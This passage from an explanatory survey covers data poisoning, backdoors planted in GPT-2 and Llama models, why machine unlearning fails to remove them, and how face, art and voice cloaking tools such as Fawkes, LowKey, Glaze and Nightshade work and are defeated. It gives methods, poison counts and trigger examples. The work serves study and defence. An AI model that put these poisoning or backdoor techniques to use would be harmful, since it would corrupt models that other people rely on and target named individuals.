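The size of this effect varies. The 2020 study also found that on two standard datasets about people, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. But *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness and privacy in machine learning, cites work that found unequal losses even with slightly unbalanced data and loose privacy settings, and similar results for unusual cases in medical X-rays. Dora's case is more extreme than that of a minority group, because she is one person.

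Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that regularization can help the attacker, even though it reduces the effect of any one example by penalizing large parameters. A strongly penalized model is less able to fit a few poisoned points separately, and may make worse errors on everything else. Defenders can instead train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, which lets them prove limits on the effect of a few poisoned examples.

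Geiping and colleagues also proposed simulating attacks during training. At each step, the trainer randomly splits a batch of pictures into pretend poisons and pretend targets, picks a false label for the targets, and alters the poisons by gradient matching. The model then trains on both groups with their true labels, so it learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. A real attacker would alter the pictures over 250 rounds and would have to use a surrogate model. The trainer uses only five rounds but has the exact model in its current state, which partly makes up for the smaller number of rounds.

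Geiping and colleagues report that this defence reduced accuracy less than differentially private training did and withstood attacks designed against it. It assumes that real poison resembles the simulated kind and changes the pictures by no more than a limit the trainer sets in advance. Because the trainer doesn't know the victim, they draw the pretend targets from the whole dataset. Among millions of pictures, Dora's would seldom be chosen, so her protection depends on whether the resistance learned from other people's pictures carries over to hers. Trainers have used a related approach against people who cloak their own pictures, by retraining face recognisers on cloaked photographs.

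### Removing the poison afterwards

If the trainer discovers the poison only after training, perhaps through a complaint or an audit of the model, they can delete it and retrain from scratch, but this is very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that adjust the finished model and aim to make it behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The models were ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2, a 355-million-parameter language model that they had trained to judge film reviews. In each case, 1.5% of the training data was poison. One attack used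 gradient matching to make the image classifier misclassify chosen pictures. Another planted a backdoor in GPT-2 that changed its verdict on reviews containing a particular word, such as "Disney".

None of the eight methods matched retraining across the different attacks. Some continued training on the clean data. After an indiscriminate attack had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, continued training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But it usually failed to remove targeted poison, even when overall accuracy was good. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step on the poisoned examples so that the model gets worse at them, helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the indiscriminate attack, it reduced the classifier to random guessing.

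Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poison are hard to remove from a trained model. Poison changes the model's parameters much more than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a short correction may not go far enough. The change also seems to be almost at right angles to the changes that clean examples produce, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it. Their evidence for both reasons comes from simple linear models, and it is unclear how well it applies to large networks.

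Later work has mostly refined this result. *MUBox* (2025) compares unlearning methods on the same kind of image classifier, again with all the poison identified. Their effectiveness varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of examples with flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, accepts Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding. It treats poison as an especially informative test because poison changes a model's behaviour indirectly. A model might still behave as the attacker wanted even if it no longer repeated any of the planted text.

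The trainer will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples, and even full retraining can bring the problem back if some of them remain in the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was bad, retraining without 80% of the bad examples did not remove their effects. One method removed a simple backdoor when the trainer knew only 10% of the poison. It weakens the parameters that are unusually important for the known poison, so it doesn't need the rest of the data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved this method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points.

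But Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that Potion failed badly on random label errors. They attribute this to how little the errors have in common. In a backdoor attack, every poisoned picture has the same trigger and the same false label, so the model probably stores the connection in a few places, where Potion can weaken it. Random errors have no shared pattern and are stored across the network. A shared pattern makes retraining less effective, however, because a few overlooked examples can teach it to the model again. A false story about Dora, copied onto many websites, would probably behave like the backdoor. If the trainer found 90 of 100 copies and retrained without them, the other ten might be enough to teach the model the story again.

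REM, a method proposed by Schoepf and colleagues, adds spare neurons to the model. It first makes the original part of the model forget the known poison, then trains on all the data again while steering the known poison through the spare neurons. This is meant to draw undiscovered poison there too, and the trainer discards the spare neurons at the end. A small image classifier correctly classified 35% of the corrupted images before any treatment, 54% after retraining and 81% with REM. These figures are averages over three kinds of corruption and over cases in which the trainer knew between 10% and 100% of the bad examples. REM still requires the trainer to have found some of the poison.

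A trainer can also believe the poison is gone when the model has only switched to a different error. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) shows that gradient ascent is prone to this because lowering the score of the attacker's label raises the scores of all the others. The trigger may keep its influence and produce a different wrong answer. A recogniser that used to mistake Dora for Alice might start mistaking her for Carol, and a test that counted only confusions with Alice would show success. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, which requires the trainer to know the trigger or reconstruct it. Their method also doesn't suit poison against a named person, where the trigger is the name itself, because a chatbot that gave the same answer with or without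 "Dora Venn" in the question would have lost the true information about her along with the false.

Removing one backdoor may weaken others that the trainer has not found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models of one to eight billion parameters, each with several backdoors triggered by three-word phrases. To remove one backdoor, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. They suggest that trainers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, which might also weaken an attacker's. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the others. A planted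 claim that Dora lost her licence is probably closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language.

Bouger and colleagues also trained the models on clean text alone, and all the backdoors survived. Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in experiments on small models that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a trainer mixes them with similar clean examples. A batch of data that seems harmless when tested separately may therefore be harmful in the full training set.

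## Face cloaking and how trainers defeated it, 2020 to 2026

People who cloak their own photographs have an advantage over the attackers described so far, because they decide which pictures to post and the pictures already carry the right name. Dora Venn, for example, may want patients to recognise her on the clinic's website without letting a company that scrapes the site identify her from security camera footage. From 2020 she could run her portrait through a free program called Fawkes before the clinic posted it. Users had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021, but strong evidence that it did not protect them emerged that year.

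### How Fawkes works

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, begin by choosing another identity. Using a surrogate model, the program compares Dora's photographs with those of other people in a public collection and picks someone whose embeddings are very different from hers. Call this person Carol. The program then changes the pixels in each of Dora's photographs so as to

minimize ‖g(x′) − g(t)‖ while keeping d(x, x′) < ρ.

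Here x is Dora's original photograph, x′ is the cloaked version, t is a photograph of Carol, and g is the surrogate. The function d measures how different the two versions look to a person, and ρ is the largest difference the program allows. The calculation is close to Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision, but it sets a fixed limit on visible changes instead of penalizing them. Dora posts x′ and keeps x private. If the effect carries over to the company's model, the company will associate her name with the wrong facial features.

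Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses one. The company's model puts Dora's real face at 0, Alice's at 3 and Carol's at 10. The cloak uses Carol's face only to set the direction in which it moves Dora's posted pictures, which end up at 9. A security camera then takes an ordinary photograph of Dora, which the model puts at 0.2. That is 8.8 away from the pictures filed under "Dora Venn" but only 2.8 away from Alice's, so the system identifies her as Alice.

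Fawkes changes the pictures that the company collects, not the one that the camera takes. Shan and colleagues assumed that the company would train a classifier on the collected pictures, with one output for each person. They reported that such classifiers failed to identify the user in more than 95% of the user's uncloaked photographs. This share, called the protection rate, was 100% in their tests on commercial services.

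Shan and colleagues also found that Fawkes's protection rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of the user's pictures in the training data were uncloaked, and to 64% against a recogniser trained to be very resistant to small changes. They admitted that the tool was not future-proof.

### Tests against larger systems

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, doubted that these results would hold for real systems. The Fawkes tests on commercial services had used a gallery of only 50 images (the stored pictures with known names) and counted only the first match. Police often go through a longer list of possible suspects, so a cloak that moves Dora from first place to fifth does not protect her. Large systems also seldom train on each person's pictures. They use an extractor, a network that computes embeddings, already trained on a large collection of other faces, and just add Dora's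 pictures to the gallery.

Cherepanova and colleagues built their own tool, LowKey, to alter these gallery pictures. It has no Carol. It moves Dora's embedding as far as possible from its real position, in whatever direction works. Leaving out some scaling and the step that finds and crops the face, LowKey maximizes

½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² + ½‖g(x) − g(B(x′))‖² − α·v(x, x′),

averaged over four surrogate models. B blurs the picture, v measures the visible difference, and α sets how much that difference counts. The term with B is there because a company might blur pictures to remove a cloak. Blurring did defeat cloaks computed without this term, but not cloaks computed with it.

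For the main test, Cherepanova and colleagues used pictures of 530 people, chose 100 of them at random, and cloaked all of their gallery pictures. They then tested whether the Amazon and Microsoft services could identify those 100 people from uncloaked photographs. Amazon's gallery also contained a million pictures of other people. The table gives the share of photographs that each service recognised.

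| Service and measure | Uncloaked gallery | Gallery cloaked with Fawkes | Gallery cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

At its strongest setting, Fawkes gave almost no protection against a searcher willing to look through 50 matches. LowKey worked extremely well, but only against the two services as they existed at the time, and Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledged that more robust recognisers might defeat it.

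### Pictures that are too easy to learn from

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried something different. A model learns from its errors: if it makes almost no error on a picture, the gradient is almost zero and training on that picture changes very little. They therefore looked for noise δ that makes a training picture x as easy as possible to match with its correct label y:

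min over θ of min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Here θ stands for the surrogate's parameters, L is its error, and the noise can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The software trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to reduce the error further, and repeats. A model that later trains on these pictures learns to rely on the noise, which ordinary photographs lack.

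On CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy fell from about 95% to 20% when every training picture had the noise. Huang and colleagues then tested the noise on faces. They computed it from pictures of 100 people and used it to protect a separate group of 50, in a training set that also contained 10,525 unprotected people. The trained recogniser identified the 50 protected people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

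This method alters only what a model learns in training, and a company may not need to learn anything from Dora's pictures. The same recogniser could still judge fairly well whether two clean photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces from the photographs of the 10,525 other people. Huang and colleagues note that about 2,600 people are enough to train a good extractor. Its accuracy at comparing faces fell to near chance only when everyone's training photographs contained the noise. So the method could protect Dora from a classifier that has to learn to name her, but it is much weaker against a system that compares embeddings.

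A related problem is that adding noise to some pictures does not stop a model from learning from the rest. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had the noise, the network's accuracy was 86.9%, hardly better than the 84.3% it reached with only the clean 20%, so the noisy pictures were nearly useless for training.

Huang and colleagues also found that adversarial training, in which the trainer slightly alters each picture to increase the model's error and trains on the result, brought accuracy back up to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that the noise keeps the error low on the picture itself, but slightly altered versions still produce large errors, so the model can learn from them. The paper proposed computing noise that keeps the error low on the altered versions too.

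*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective changes to images, describes work in which converting pictures to greyscale weakened the early noise. It also describes later work on trainers who start from a model that already has good embeddings. Researchers designed new noise for each case, but people who had already posted pictures with the older noise could not change the copies that others had made.

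### The repeated game

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues formalized cloaking as a game. In the static version, the user cloaks some photos, the trainer builds a model from them, and somebody tests the model on an uncloaked photo. The user wins if the model misidentifies that photo and the cloaked photos still look like the originals. Most tests of cloaking tools take this form, giving the trainer one attempt with a model that the tool's designer could examine in advance.

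In the repeated version, the user posts new pictures in each round, and the trainer keeps everything from earlier rounds. Both can change their methods between rounds. Suppose Dora posts a cloaked portrait in round j. She needs

f_i(x) ≠ "Dora Venn" for every round i ≥ j,

for as long as she still looks like her portrait. The trainer needs only one round in which a model gets her right. From then on, the trainer can ignore all of Dora's newer pictures and use the old portrait. If each new generation of models had just a 20% chance of resisting her cloak, and the chances were independent, the cloak would survive five generations with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and ten with a probability of 11%.

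Dora also never learns whether her cloak worked, because the company's model is private. The trainer can usually download the cloaking tool and experiment with it. Trainers of language models also benefit from acting second, since they can go back over old text with newer filters.

Dora gains the advantage if she wears something that fools the camera, because the company then has to commit to a model first and she can adapt to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude such disguises from their argument, along with tools that replace a face so thoroughly that people cannot recognise it.

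### The trainer who knows the tool

An adaptive trainer knows which tool people are using and trains against it. *Oriole* (2021) had already raised the possibility that someone with full access to a model's parameters could get around Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a trainer only needs to run the public tool on some pictures and look at the output.

The experiments used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked 70% of their pictures, which the trainer would collect, and the other 30% were left uncloaked for testing. The recogniser used the usual method of finding the closest stored picture. Each result is an average over 20 runs with different people. Against an ordinary extractor called WebFace, the cloaks worked reasonably well. The error rate was 55% to 77% for people who used one of the tools, compared with 8% for people who used none.

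These rates are lower than the 95% that Shan and colleagues reported, partly because the recognisers were different. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed extractor, as in some of the original Fawkes tests, the error rate rose to at least 93%. Such classifiers are easier to poison than recognisers that search for the closest picture.

They then acted as the adaptive trainer. They took the pictures of 265 of the celebrities, cloaked many of them with Fawkes and LowKey, and labeled each person's cloaked and uncloaked pictures with the same name. They added a final layer with one output per person, trained the whole network on both kinds of picture, and then removed that layer. The resulting extractor had learned to give a person's cloaked and uncloaked pictures similar embeddings. In the one-number example, Dora's cloaked portrait might now land at 0.5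 instead of 9, close enough to match a camera photograph at 0.2.

All the cloaks failed against this extractor, even for people whose pictures were not used in the training. The error rate for those people was no higher than for the average user. The extractor also resisted the cloaks in a second collection, with 150 celebrities. The extra training took only 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is trivial for any company that can scrape the web. It is also easier than ordinary adversarial training, because a cloak doesn't change once it is posted, whereas the harmful changes in adversarial training adapt to the model as it learns.

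A trainer could also accidentally teach an extractor to ignore cloaks by building it from both cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same people. Many people will have both online, perhaps because a friend posted uncloaked ones.

An adaptive trainer can also detect a person's cloaked pictures, discard them and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, it found 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes also found nearly all the LowKey pictures, but one trained only on LowKey found just 43.9% of the Fawkes pictures.

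Half the pictures in these tests were cloaked, which makes the precision look better than it would be on the open web. If only 100 pictures in a million were cloaked, a detector with the same error rates would flag nearly all of them, along with about 2,000 ordinary ones. Losing a few clean pictures does almost no harm to training. The false alarms matter more for another danger that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention, that police might take an interest in people who use cloaks, because most of the people singled out would never have used one.

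### The trainer who waits

An oblivious trainer knows nothing about cloaking and moves to a newer model when one comes out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools against seven extractors that nobody had trained to resist cloaks. The original version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, its own surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, used a newer surrogate, Celeb1M. It caused a 100% error rate against Celeb1M and worked against several older extractors. But it failed against MagFace, which came out in March 2021, and against a version of CLIP, the image-and-caption model described earlier, that the researchers had adapted to faces. LowKey defeated MagFace but mostly failed against the adapted CLIP.

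Someone who had used the old version of Fawkes might hope to regain protection by switching to the new one. To test this, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put the old cloak on half of a person's pictures and the new cloak on the other half. Celeb1M's error rate was 6%, compared with 100% when all the pictures had the new cloak. The old cloak does not move an embedding far in Celeb1M, so those pictures stay near the person's real position and the system can still match the person to them, wherever the pictures with the new cloak are.

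A single uncloaked picture does similar damage. Nearly everyone has one somewhere, such as the photo on Dora's forgotten résumé on the job site. In the one-number example, that photo might be at 0.1, only 0.1 away from the camera's photograph, however many cloaked portraits there were at 9. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one such picture was enough to defeat the existing tools, even if the person had cloaked all the others. A trainer could therefore avoid cloaked pictures of most adults by using only pictures from before 2020, when no popular cloaking tool existed.

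Shan and colleagues had seen this problem and suggested that people could help one another. If other accounts post pictures whose embeddings lie near that of Dora's real face, a photograph of her may match one of those first. *FoggySight* proposed a similar scheme. But Dora's friends cannot add pictures to a collection that a company scraped before they started posting them.

The evidence that cloaks fail with time is thinner than the evidence about adaptive trainers. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace a month before version 1.0 of Fawkes. These experiments show that cloaks can fail against unfamiliar models, which is slightly different from showing that they expire. The adapted CLIP was also not quite the work of an oblivious trainer. Ordinary training on faces made it accurate but removed most of its resistance to cloaks, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mixed the parameters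 of the original and adapted models:

θ = 0.6·θ_adapted + 0.4·θ_CLIP.

The mixed model recognised 92% of ordinary photographs and had a 16% error rate for LowKey users. The mixture was reportedly chosen because it did well on both measures, but a trainer unaware of LowKey could not have checked the second. The error rate for LowKey users was about double the normal one, but a system that identifies Dora in five out of six photographs still gives her very little privacy.

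In an experiment covering a longer period, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues altered ordinary photographs from ImageNet to fool four models available in 2015, then tested the altered pictures on 14 models proposed between late 2015 and 2020. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of these correctly, compared with 76% of the originals. One from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of the originals, so the changes still reduced its accuracy by 26 percentage points. The effect faded considerably over the five years, but unevenly, and a model from 2019 scored lower than one from 2018.

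A company can recognise the few people who use cloaks without replacing its best recogniser with a more resistant but slightly less accurate one. It can run the accurate model first and turn to the resistant one only when the closest match is unusually far away, which is typical of a cloaked user. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs went through both models. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and resisted the cloaks.

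### Whether users could win an arms race

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that cloaking cannot lead to an arms race, although something like one was already happening. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported evidence in early 2021 that Microsoft's Azure service had trained against their cloaks, and quickly updated the tool. UChicago's *fawkes tech review* describes a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between the developers and Azure. The release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023) list a newer extractor and a random choice of models when the program computes a cloak.

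Cherepanova and colleagues found a protection rate of only about 26% on Azure, where Shan and colleagues had reported 100%. Azure's training might explain the difference, but so could the small gallery in the original test, and the published figures are not enough to settle the matter.

But the update helps only with pictures that people have not yet posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a better cloak cannot restore the protection an older one has lost, and their experiment with the two versions of Fawkes supports this. How widely the conclusion applies depends on three premises.

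One assumption is that faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a system with pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. The assumption seems safe enough for adults but is less convincing for children, whose early pictures go out of date sooner and who may have no uncloaked pictures online yet. A child whose pictures were well cloaked from the start would not already be exposed by uncloaked ones, but once the child had grown up, each cloaked picture would still have to work against about a decade of new models.

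The argument also assumes that pictures remain available once they have been scraped, which is not always true. DataComp CommonPool, for example, contains only the pictures' addresses, so if the clinic replaces Dora's portrait, later users will get the new one. But companies that keep their own copies are unaffected, and one copy is enough for the argument to hold. A law that forced companies to delete their copies would undermine this assumption more effectively than a better cloak could. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues themselves argue that people should look to legislation for protection.

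The last premise is that models keep improving. Higher accuracy does not guarantee resistance to cloaks, as LowKey's success against MagFace shows, so an oblivious trainer may have to wait some time for a model that resists them. The premise matters less for an adaptive trainer, who does not need to wait for a better model.

Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about cloaking in general. They argue that all models trained with gradients share a weakness to changes that people cannot see, and that a decade of new designs has not removed it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that their adapted CLIP has such weaknesses and that somebody could design a cloak for it. There will probably always be a cloak that works against today's recogniser, but Dora would need to have applied it to her portrait years ago.

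Cloaks might still be worthwhile if they made recognition without consent harder and more expensive, which is how a 2020 UChicago CS article presents them. In it, Ben Zhao, one of the developers of Fawkes, said that he expected some short-term countermeasures but believed such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. This aim is more modest than making Dora unrecognisable, and the argument about the repeated game does not rule it out, but success is doubtful because adaptive training takes few resources. A cloak may still stop a careless company, or a stranger with an old recogniser who has not thought about cloaks. Zhao's group went on to build Glaze and Nightshade, which apply related ideas to image generators.

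Secret randomness is probably the most promising way for users to resist an adaptive trainer. The trainer in these experiments succeeded because the public tool alters everyone's pictures in much the same way, so an extractor that has learned to ignore cloaks on celebrities also ignores Dora's. If each user's cloak depended on a secret random choice, learning to ignore one person's cloak might not help with the next. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem. Fawkes 1.0 chooses models at random, but they defeated that version, and a trainer can run the program repeatedly to collect examples of each choice. Even a successful design would not stop an oblivious trainer from waiting for a model that resists all such cloaks.

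Users could also cooperate to mislead the system that combines two models. If Alice cloaked her pictures to match Dora's real face, a photograph of Dora would produce a close, confident match with "Alice", and the company would see no reason to run its resistant model. But the company could check whether the matching picture is cloaked, and run the resistant model if it is. Alice would then need a cloak that also evades the detector, and she would have to post it before knowing which detector the company will use.

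Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge some limits. They used tidy collections of celebrity pictures, and only one person cloaked their pictures at a time, which may have made the trainer's task easier than it would be with real scraping. But they also counted only the first match and used faces that were already cropped and aligned, both of which helped the user. Their experiments cover particular tools and models, so the broader claim that no future cloak can work rests on the argument about who moves first. That argument is strong for someone like Dora, who already has an uncloaked picture online, but weaker for a person who has none and faces a company that does not try very hard.

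### FaceCloak and testing in 2026

Fawkes was still available in early 2026, according to BGR, and researchers were still publishing new cloaks. In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) present FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. From this, an image generator makes eight synthetic pictures of the same face with different expressions, lighting and poses. The program then computes a single pattern of changes, δ, that works on all eight, by minimizing the average of

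‖g(s + δ) − g(far)‖ − ‖g(s + δ) − g(near)‖.

Here s is one of the synthetic pictures, and "far" and "near" are the gallery pictures least and most similar to the user's. The result moves away from the user's closest lookalike and towards the person who resembles them least. The program allows larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in areas of fine detail, where people are less likely to notice them. The user can then add the same pattern to any photograph without further computation.

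Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak on two collections of 500 people each. Averaged over six recognisers, the protection rate was 85% to 88% on the first collection, depending on the surrogate, and about 81% on the second, a set of celebrities. The averages fell to 79% to 83% and about 75% when a correct name anywhere among the five closest matches counted as a failure. Results for single recognisers ranged from 73% to 98%. These results are better than those published for earlier tools that also use one pattern per person.

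However, Yahn and colleagues reversed the usual setup by cloaking the query, the photograph that somebody is trying to identify, and filling the gallery with uncloaked pictures of the same person. This would be the right test if a stranger copied Dora's cloaked portrait from the clinic's website and used a face search engine to find her other pictures. It does not show what happens when a company scrapes the cloaked portrait into its gallery and then receives an ordinary photograph from a camera. In a gallery like the one they used, an ordinary photograph of Dora would probably match at once, because uncloaked pictures of her would already be there.

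The tests also leave out both kinds of trainer that defeated Fawkes and LowKey. The ten recognisers tested date from 2015 to 2021 and include neither MagFace nor CLIP. Yahn and colleagues found that the cloak mostly survives added noise, blurring, compression, and changes in brightness and contrast, but they did not retrain a recogniser on FaceCloak pictures or build a detector for them. The high protection rates were therefore measured in the static game, where Fawkes and LowKey had also done well.

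Using the same pattern on every photograph may create a weakness. Because FaceCloak adds δ to each picture, anyone who has both the original and the cloaked version of one photograph could in principle subtract one from the other to recover the pattern, then remove most of it from all of Dora's other pictures. This would require no model training, though compression would blur the recovered pattern, and nobody seems to have tried it on FaceCloak.

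Zhang and colleagues find that researchers have mostly tested protective changes to images against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all. They warn that a company can still respond to face cloaks by switching to another recogniser, restoring a nearly clean picture before running the recogniser, or learning to filter out the cloaks. They recommend that future tests routinely include switching and restoration, and measure how much private information gets through even when recognition fails.

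## Cloaking against image and voice generators, 2023 to 2026

Suppose Dora Venn also paints watercolours and records exercise videos for her patients. Anyone who downloads this material can use AI to make paintings in her style, pictures of her face and recordings in her voice. Cloaking tools meant to prevent this kind of imitation appeared in 2023. Fawkes works against face recognisers, which choose one name from a list, so its cloak either changes the name or doesn't. An imitation can be slightly wrong, and somebody has to judge whether it is still good enough to cost Dora a sale or fool her patients.

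The trainer may be a company that builds an image generator from billions of scraped pictures, or someone at home who fine-tunes a finished generator (trains it a little further) on a few of Dora's pictures. Fine-tuning on about 20 paintings takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card, according to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023).

### What each tool protects

Glaze protects an artist's style against fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues first tried Fawkes and LowKey on image generators and found that they worked poorly, even with clearly visible changes. A face recogniser's embeddings contain mainly what distinguishes one face from another, but a generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its embedding, so that embedding also covers objects, positions and colours. A cloak that shifts all of these reaches the limit on visible changes before it moves the style very far.

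Glaze therefore begins by using a generator to repaint Dora's picture x in a very different style T, such as Van Gogh's. If Ω(x, T) is the repainted version and Φ computes embeddings, the program looks for a change δ that

minimizes ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² while keeping the visible size of δ below p.

Both versions show the same harbour with the same boats, so their embeddings differ mainly in style, and δ mainly changes the style part of the embedding. Dora posts x + δ, which still looks like her watercolour. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on such pictures and asks for a painting by Dora Venn should get a picture closer to Van Gogh's style.

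Over 1,100 artists took part in the Glaze surveys. Raters considered four working artists protected in about 5% of cases when an imitator had their original pictures, and in 94% when the artists used Glaze. The figure was still 87% in a test where artists had cloaked only a quarter of their work. An imitation too ugly to use also counted as a success for Glaze. The researchers also tried the adaptive training with which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had defeated face cloaks, and raters still judged the protection successful at least 88% of the time. Shan and colleagues explain that a weakened cloak rarely changes which name a recogniser picks, but any remaining effect shows in a generated picture.

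Nightshade, from the same group, works at an earlier stage and damages the generator for all its users rather than protecting any particular picture. This is supposed to give companies a reason to leave artists' work alone. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, taught generators to draw a cat when asked for a dog. The program makes typical pictures of cats, then slightly alters real photographs of dogs until their embeddings match those of the cat pictures. The captions still correctly mention a dog, so this is clean-label poison, much like feature collision.

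About 100 Nightshade pictures were usually enough to corrupt what a model generates for one word, compared with 500 to 1,000 crudely mislabelled ones. Nightshade needs fewer because its pictures all push the model in the same direction. Ordinary photographs of dogs, for example, differ in so many ways that their effects on the model partly cancel out.

But the figure of 100 depends heavily on how much clean data the model is learning from. Three of the four models in the experiments were finished generators that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pictures, so 100 poisons made up 0.1% of the update. They trained the fourth from scratch on a million pictures, and found that the number of poisons needed was about 2% of the number of clean pictures related to the word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of the captions contain "dog", which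 is 600,000 pictures. If the 2% still held at that scale, a trainer starting from scratch would have to pick up

0.02 × 600,000 = 12,000

poisoned pictures of dogs. Rarer subjects would need fewer, and a private person's name is very rare. An attacker could probably use the same method to make a generator draw something else whenever anyone asked for Dora.

Anti-DreamBooth protects photographs of a person. DreamBooth is a popular way of fine-tuning a generator on a few pictures of somebody so that it can show them in any scene. The generators in question are diffusion models, which learn by guessing what noise the training software has added to a picture. They can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, alter the photographs to make this guessing as hard as possible, by maximizing the average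 of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖².

Here x_t is the cloaked photograph after t steps of added noise, ε is that noise, and ε_θ is the model's guess at the noise, given the caption c. The program changes the photograph to make the model's error as large as possible, whereas Huang and colleagues' unlearnable noise made it as small as possible. Because an imitator will fine-tune a model on the cloaked photographs, the program also fine-tunes a surrogate model on them and recalculates the changes as the surrogate trains.

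For 50 people in one collection of faces, the share of generated pictures without a detectable face rose from 7% to 63%. In pictures with a detectable face, its similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was weaker in a second collection, where the share rose from 10% to 31% and the similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50. In a test with 40 volunteers, the average number of pictures that showed the right person fell from 3.7 to 1.2 out of six.

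In the same paper, ordinary JPEG compression weakened the cloak. Only 8% to 19% of the pictures generated from compressed photographs lacked a face, and similarity recovered to between 0.49 and 0.59. Van Le and colleagues still considered the cloak reasonably robust because the pictures remained poor in quality. That is not very reassuring for Dora, since a blotchy fake that is recognisably her can still do harm.

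AntiFake protects a voice at the point when someone uses a recording to clone it. Many voice-cloning systems do not have to train on Dora's speech. They compute an embedding from a few seconds of it, and an already trained model then reads out any text in her voice. AntiFake changes what the model extracts from her recording, not the model itself. In *AntiFake* (2023), Yu, Zhai and Zhang reported a protection rate of over 95% against five speech synthesizers, even without access to the synthesizers' workings. According to the developers' code page, WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake*, the program picks another speaker, partly by comparing embeddings and partly by human judgement, and shifts the recording towards that person's voice.

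### Tests against people who clean the pictures

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first thorough test of the style cloaks. The researchers studied Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and another style cloak called Mist, using work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They cloaked every picture, which favoured the tools, then fine-tuned a generator on 18 pictures per artist, either with the cloaks intact or after applying one of four cleaning methods. Three of these methods only process the pictures before fine-tuning, using software that anyone can download.

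Crowd workers then compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model fine-tuned on cloaked art and one from a model fine-tuned on the originals. They chose the better-looking picture or, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style. They would choose the picture from the model trained on cloaked art 50% of the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

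With the most effective cleaning method, which combined added noise with an ordinary upscaling program, the median score was above 40% for all three tools, so the cloaks kept a small part of their effect. That remaining effect disappeared when Hönig and colleagues took the best of the four methods for each picture, although this compares four attempts with one. Noise and upscaling worked about equally well for the historical artists (42%) and the contemporary ones (44%), whereas Glaze's developers had criticised an earlier removal method for having little effect on artists who were not already famous.

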